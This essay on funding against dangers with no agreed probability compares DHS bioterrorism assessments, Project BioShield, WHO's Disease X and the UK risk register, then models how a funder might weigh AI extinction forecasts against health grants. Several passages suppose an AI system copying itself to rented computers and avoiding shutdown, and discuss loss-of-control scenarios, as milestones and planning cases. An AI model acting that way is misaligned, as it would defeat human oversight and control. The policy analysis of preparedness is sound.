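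DHS classified the report as secret, and even officials who could read it saw no expected death tolls. DHS (2008) explains that it expressed each agent's risk as a share of the total, which it set at 1 or 100. Two agents with 60 and 40 expected deaths a year would therefore score 60% and 40%, and so would two agents with 60,000 and 40,000. DHS leaders said that they and the White House wanted relative risk. Readers could use these scores to rank anthrax against plague, but not to rank either against influenza. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, pointed out in 2008 that the assessment did not show how worried people should be about bioterrorism compared with other threats.

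### The 2008 review

DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found that the models were far more detailed than the data could support and that mathematical mistakes had corrupted the results. Parnell and his co-authors, all members of the review committee, add that the committee unanimously judged the assessment unsuitable for managing risk.

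The committee's main objection was that DHS had treated terrorists like earthquakes, even though terrorists adapt to defenses. They might switch to plague, for example, if the government stockpiled anthrax vaccine. The committee wanted the model to predict attackers' choices instead of relying on fixed probabilities supplied by experts. Forecasts of AI misuse would have the same problem, because an attacker would look for whichever AI system had the weakest safeguards.

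Parnell and colleagues also argue that multiplying small probabilities makes a real danger look insignificant. Before September 2001, experts would have put a low probability both on terrorists choosing the World Trade Center and on their using aeroplanes as weapons. This argument is weaker, because an event tree multiplies the probabilities along each branch and then adds up the branches. A thousand different plots, each with a 0.01% chance, add up to about 10%. The total will be too low only if the experts overlook some plots or underestimate their probabilities.

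DHS rejected much of the criticism in its reply to a draft of the review. It said the experts had considered terrorists' goals when they gave their probabilities. It also said the committee's alternative assumed terrorists could work out which attack would kill the most people, which the government's own modellers could not always do. DHS accepted only one of the alleged mathematical errors and said it had not affected the results. It added that a simpler method had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities.

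DHS also accused the committee of reviewing the wrong disease model, partly on the basis of an email from the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had heard roughly an hour of presentations on a model planned for 2008. DHS may well be right about the mix-up, but Lipsitch was right that a complex model without adequate data is likely to make the conclusions worse.

DHS defended its use of relative risk less convincingly. It replied that restoring the absolute figures would take only the "push of a button", which makes it harder to see why it withheld them from the people setting priorities.

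The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 such assessments since 2004. They had directly informed only 2 of the 12 response plans GAO identified, but they had more influence on purchasing. A separate GAO audit found that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had based its 2007 priorities for drugs and vaccines mainly on risk assessments by HHS and DHS.

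### Material threat determinations

Project BioShield, the largest dedicated fund for buying those drugs and vaccines, did not depend on the experts' probabilities. Congress created it in 2004 because companies saw little profit in treatments for diseases that almost nobody catches. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* explains that HHS can promise to buy a product up to ten years before it is ready, but only if DHS has determined that the agent it targets poses a "material threat" to the US population, serious enough to affect national security.

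To make that decision, DHS estimates how many people a plausible, high-consequence attack would expose to an agent. HHS then estimates how many of them would fall ill or die. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011) reports that, according to HHS, the DHS assessments do not include the probability that anyone will use the agent.

The review process was informal and had no written procedure. DHS produced 17 of these assessments between 2004 and 2010 and consulted other departments in at least four different ways. For some assessments it held two workshops with outside officials, and for one it held none. HHS, which had to buy medicines based on the results, complained that DHS had not involved it in key decisions.

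Congress set aside $5.593 billion for Project BioShield's first ten years. HHS committed about $3.3 billion of it to products against anthrax, smallpox, botulism, radiation and nerve agents, and Congress moved or cancelled most of the rest. Smallpox accounted for about $1.1 billion. Nobody has caught smallpox since 1978, so its disease burden is zero, and a funder who allocated money strictly by burden would have bought no smallpox products.

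Smallpox is only a partial precedent for AI. It killed enormous numbers of people before vaccination eradicated it, so doctors know what the virus does, and the uncertainty is about whether anyone will release it. With AI, people also disagree about whether the technology could kill on that scale.

Project BioShield still receives money. Its budget is $850 million in 2026, and ASPR, the HHS agency that prepares for emergencies, asks for $725 million for 2027 in its *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026). Some of the purchases have been useful without an attack, as doctors have used the smallpox vaccines against mpox, a related disease, and the Ebola treatments in recent outbreaks.

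A test without probabilities lets officials act when nobody can agree on how likely a threat is, but it gives them no way to tell when they have spent enough. ASPR (2026) puts the total need for medical countermeasures at $66.9 billion for 2025 to 2029, and says it calculated this figure "without regard to competing priorities". The administration's proposed funding level for 2026 would leave half of that need unmet. Nobody can tell from the figure whether funding the other half would save more lives than spending the same money on heart disease.

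It can also favour dramatic threats over probable ones. ASPR's *PHEMCE Priority Threats* marks plague and nerve agents as material threats, but not pandemic influenza, which has its own budget line. That line gets $308 million in 2026, about a third of what Project BioShield gets, although influenza accounts for most of the expected deaths in Madhav and colleagues' pandemic model. Other agencies also spend on influenza, so this doesn't show that the government neglects it, but it does show that the budgets don't follow expected deaths.

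### WHO's Disease X

In 2018 WHO added "Disease X" to its list of priorities for epidemic research. WHO's *Prioritizing diseases for research and development in emergency contexts* uses the name for the possibility that a pathogen "currently unknown to cause human disease" could cause a serious international epidemic. The list also includes known diseases such as Ebola and Lassa fever, but WHO says it doesn't show which diseases are most likely to cause the next epidemic. COVID-19 appeared less than two years later and fitted the definition of Disease X, although the list already included SARS, which is caused by a closely related virus.

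WHO has since changed its method. For *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), more than 200 scientists from over 50 countries assessed 1,652 pathogens, grouped into 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria. WHO looks at whole families because research on one member may help against an unknown relative. Separate expert groups made recommendations for the families, and an advisory committee reviewed those recommendations. WHO acknowledges gaps in the evidence on how some pathogens spread and how dangerous they are, but considers the method valid because the groups' results were consistent. That is weak support, since experts who lack the same evidence can agree and still be wrong.

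WHO's list guides research but doesn't fund it, so the money has to come from other funders. ASPR had a Disease X budget of $10 million in both 2025 and 2026, about 1% of its spending on developing new medical products, and requested nothing for 2027. Adding an unknown danger to a list is easy, but funding for it is vulnerable to cuts because there are no patients to object.

Planning for Disease X supports preparing for an event that nobody can describe in detail, but unlike an AI catastrophe, a new disease has precedents. HIV and SARS were both unknown until they infected people, and scientists can study from cases like these how often new diseases emerge and what they have in common.

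### The UK National Risk Register

The UK publishes likelihoods in its National Risk Register. For each danger in the 2025 edition, government departments describe a reasonable worst case and score its likelihood and impact in five bands. The likelihood bands run from below 0.2% to above 25%. The highest impact band for deaths covers any number above 1,000, so a disaster that killed everyone in Britain would get the same score for deaths as one that killed 1,001 people.

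AI does not appear on this grid. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the register treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-running problem that can make other dangers worse, rather than as an emergency that could happen on a particular day. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, or with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening per year.

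That minimum probability would not exclude AI extinction. The median superforecaster's 0.38%, spread evenly over 78 years, is about 1 in 20,000 per year, and the median AI expert's 3% is about 1 in 2,600. The two-year limit is the greater obstacle, because most of the forecast risk probably falls after the first two years.

A government can rank a threat correctly and still prepare for it poorly. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't account for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. A later official review recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios. A high score on the register also doesn't release money by itself, so a department may still spend nothing on the threat.

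### Public money for AI safety research

Some public science funders already pay for research on AI safety. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation offered $20 million for work on safe machine-learning systems, partly with money from the charity Open Philanthropy. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a £59 million programme to develop AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million with contributions from other governments, charities and companies.

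The National Science Foundation argued that people need to rely on learning systems in settings where a failure could hurt someone. The AI Security Institute argued that without better methods, people might be unable to understand or control future systems. Neither argument depends on a probability of extinction or a number of expected deaths. The three programmes' combined funding, spread over several years, is roughly a seventh of Project BioShield's 2026 budget.

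| Programme | Who judged the danger | Probability published | Outside review | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bioterrorism assessment | Dozens of weapons experts | No, only relative risk in a secret report | National Research Council, which rejected it | Helped set HHS's priorities for drugs and vaccines |
| Material threat determinations | DHS | No | Other departments, inconsistently | $3.3 billion committed in the first ten years |
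| Disease X | WHO and outside scientists | No | WHO advisory committee | $10 million a year in the US, with none requested for 2027 |
| UK risk register | Government departments | Yes, in bands, but not for AI | Official review of the method | None directly |

These precedents show that a public body can fund work against a danger without a burden figure, and usually without an agreed probability. None of these bodies ranked such a danger against ordinary diseases, so the precedents give little support for doing so.

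### A common ranking with disease

Funders can count AI forecasts in at least five ways, and one example shows how these differ. Suppose a funder has $100 million, and each $1 million buys either of the two grants compared earlier: a health grant that saves 200 lives, or AI safety research that lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of its value. Half the forecasters put that probability at 0.3% by 2100, and the other half put it at 3%. With a world population of 8 billion, $1 million of AI safety research saves an expected 24 lives under the lower forecast and 240 under the higher one.

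The simplest option is to convert the forecast into expected deaths and enter it in the same table as disease burden. Spread over 78 years, the two forecasts come to about 308,000 and 3.1 million deaths a year, compared with 610,000 for malaria. The funder has to combine them to get one entry, and their arithmetic mean is 1.65%, or about 1.7 million deaths a year, well above malaria.

But at 1.65%, $1 million of AI safety research saves 132 expected lives, compared with 200 for health. The funder would then rank AI as the larger problem but save more expected lives by spending on health. A common ranking hides both this difference and the disagreement between the forecasters. The bioterrorism assessment shows the danger of this, because its scores looked precise but hid how large the risks were.

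### A separate account with a range

The funder could instead publish the range of forecasts separately from the disease table, with the reasons behind them and a GRADE rating, and let a board decide how to respond. Publishing the range makes a tenfold disagreement visible, unless the funder groups the forecasts into broad bands. On the UK register's scale, for example, 0.3% and 3% fall in adjacent bands.

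This is the most honest way to report the forecasts, but it gives the board no rule for dividing the money. Given the same document, one board could reasonably spend nothing and another $50 million. The decision may then depend on who argues best or what was in the news that week. The funder could reduce this problem by requiring the board to state in writing which probability it relied on and what it thought the grants would achieve. For a public funder, that statement would also partly meet the demand for public justification.

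### A capped share of the budget

A cap limits how much money a mistaken forecast can misdirect. Before seeing any forecasts, the funder sets aside a fixed share of its budget, say 2%, for dangers with no disease burden figure, and applicants compete for that money. The total stays the same however alarming the forecasts are, and even if they differ tenfold. Such a disagreement may not affect which AI safety grants win either, because doubling the probability of extinction doubles the value of every grant that lowers it by a given proportion.

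In the example, a 2% reserve is $2 million, which would save 400 lives if spent on health. Spent on AI safety, it would save an expected 48 lives if the risk of extinction is 0.3%, or 480 if the risk is 3%. If the two forecasts are equally likely, the average is 264 lives, fewer than health spending would save. The funder would therefore need another reason for the reserve, such as training researchers who could expand the field if the danger became clearer.

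The size of the cap is also arbitrary. At a risk of 3%, the funder would save 4,000 more lives by moving all $100 million to AI safety than by keeping it in health, but the cap limits the gain to 80 lives. A reserve may not stay intact, either. Congress removed about 40% of Project BioShield's first $5.593 billion, although it spent most of what it removed on related work, such as developing other countermeasures and preparing for pandemic influenza.

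### Paying first for better evidence

The funder could also pay for research into the size of the risk before deciding how to spend the rest of its budget. The value of information is how much the funder's decision would improve, on average, if it learned something first.

Without new research, the funder should spend everything on health, because AI safety averages only 132 lives per $1 million. That saves 100 × 200 = 20,000 lives. Now suppose that a perfect study could reveal which forecast is right. There is an even chance that it would find a risk of 3%, in which case the funder would choose AI safety and save 24,000 lives. Otherwise, it would choose health and save 20,000. The average is

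0.5 × 24,000 + 0.5 × 20,000 = 22,000

so the information is worth 2,000 lives if it is free. If the study costs *c* million dollars, the funder has 100 − *c* left and saves an average of 220 lives per $1 million. It breaks even when

(100 − *c*) × 220 = 20,000

which gives *c* ≈ 9.1. The funder should therefore pay at most about $9.1 million for a perfect study.

Studies can be wrong. If a study is right 80% of the time, a result of "3%" means there is an 80% chance that the risk is 3% and a 20% chance that it is 0.3%. An AI safety grant of $1 million would then save 0.8 × 240 + 0.2 × 24 ≈ 197 lives on average, which is still fewer than 200. The study would have no value to the funder, who would choose health whatever the result.

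| How often the study is right | Lives per $1 million of AI safety after a result of "3%" | Lives gained if the study is free | Most the funder should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 197 | 0 | $0 |
| 90% | 218 | 920 | $4.4 million |
| 100% | 240 | 2,000 | $9.1 million |

Disagreement between forecasts isn't enough reason to pay for research. In this example, AI safety is a better choice than health only if the risk is above 2.5%. If the forecasts were 0.1% and 1%, they would still differ tenfold, but the funder would choose health under either one, so even a perfect study wouldn't change its decision.

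Research on whether safety methods work could be worth much more than research on the size of the risk. Suppose everyone accepts a risk of 1.65%, but each $1 million of AI safety research has an even chance of lowering that risk by three millionths of its value or doing nothing. Each $1 million then saves either 396 expected lives or none, an average of 198, so the funder would again choose health. With a perfect test of the method, the funder could choose AI safety only when the method works, which raises the average to 298 lives per $1 million. The funder should pay up to about $33 million for that test.

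The US biodefence programme is a precedent for this approach. According to GAO, knowledge gaps identified in the bioterrorism assessments largely determined what the government's threat research laboratory studied. The assessments therefore helped in choosing research, even though the National Research Council considered them too weak to guide risk-management decisions.

The main weakness is that nobody knows how to run a study of extinction risk that is right 90% of the time, or how to check its accuracy. Four months of structured argument in the 2022 tournament barely changed anyone's mind. Researchers can test a safety method on today's systems, but they would still have to judge whether it would work on much more capable ones.

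### Commitments triggered by milestones

People who disagree about the risk today may agree on what would change their minds. A funder could commit to spending $2 million a year on AI safety, rising to $20 million if independent testers show that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. It could also promise to end the programme if nobody has shown this by a set date. The worried and sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study picked a similar finding as one of the strongest candidates for changing their views.

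A tenfold disagreement makes the milestone harder to choose. In the example, forecasters who say 3% already support spending on AI safety, while those who say 0.3% would need evidence that raises their forecast more than eightfold, to above 2.5%. A milestone that persuades the sceptics may come too late for new research to help, since it takes years to train scientists and finish projects.

Project BioShield shows how such commitments can work. Its contracts can pay a company up to half of the total price for reaching milestones during development. Congressional Research Service analysts report that HHS cancelled the first BioShield contract, worth $879 million for a new anthrax vaccine, when the company missed a milestone. HHS could enforce the contract because it had specified the milestone in advance.

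AI milestones are harder to enforce. Some AI companies have made if-then commitments about their own models. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic now also makes any slowdown conditional on its rivals' actions. A funder would do better to choose events that outsiders can verify and name the person who decides whether they have happened.

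### Planning without an agreed probability

Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments use capability-based planning, which starts with what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis, instead of trying to rank AI dangers by likelihood. For example, if an AI system copied itself to rented computers, someone would have to notice, and one agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to shut the computers down. Officials can check whether those arrangements exist without knowing how likely the event is.

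The team first builds a library of scenarios in four groups: loss of control, extreme concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid collecting only familiar stories, it chooses three yes-or-no features for each group, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looks for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. It then rates every government capability against every scenario. Raters ask whether the capability would be relevant, whether officials could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also score how much it would help and what side effects it would have.

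A government can then choose its own rule for ranking capabilities. A "no-regret" rule favours those that help in many scenarios without doing serious harm, while an insurance rule favours those that matter in the worst scenarios. In a pilot, getting institutions to act together and coordinating with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis, which favoured limiting the use of a dangerous AI system.

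That agreement would let a government start work before settling how cautious to be. But the evidence for it is thin. The researchers did the rating themselves, and they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, at most twice each. They accept that the results illustrate the method and don't establish a ranking.

Leaving out probabilities doesn't make the method neutral either, because every scenario in the library gets the same weight. Suppose the power to shut down a data centre would help in 7 of 28 scenarios, or 25%. If the team added 21 scenarios in which it helps, the figure would rise to 28 of 49, or 57%, even though the danger hadn't changed. The US government once used 15 scenarios for emergency planning, 12 of which involved terrorism, and this skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Choosing scenarios by fixed features makes the bias easier to see but doesn't remove it.

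For a research funder, the method is more useful for deciding what to buy than how much to spend. It could help divide a capped reserve between, say, incident detection and tools for shutting down a runaway system, but it can't show whether the reserve should be 2% or 20% of the budget, because that requires a comparison with the lives the same money would save elsewhere.
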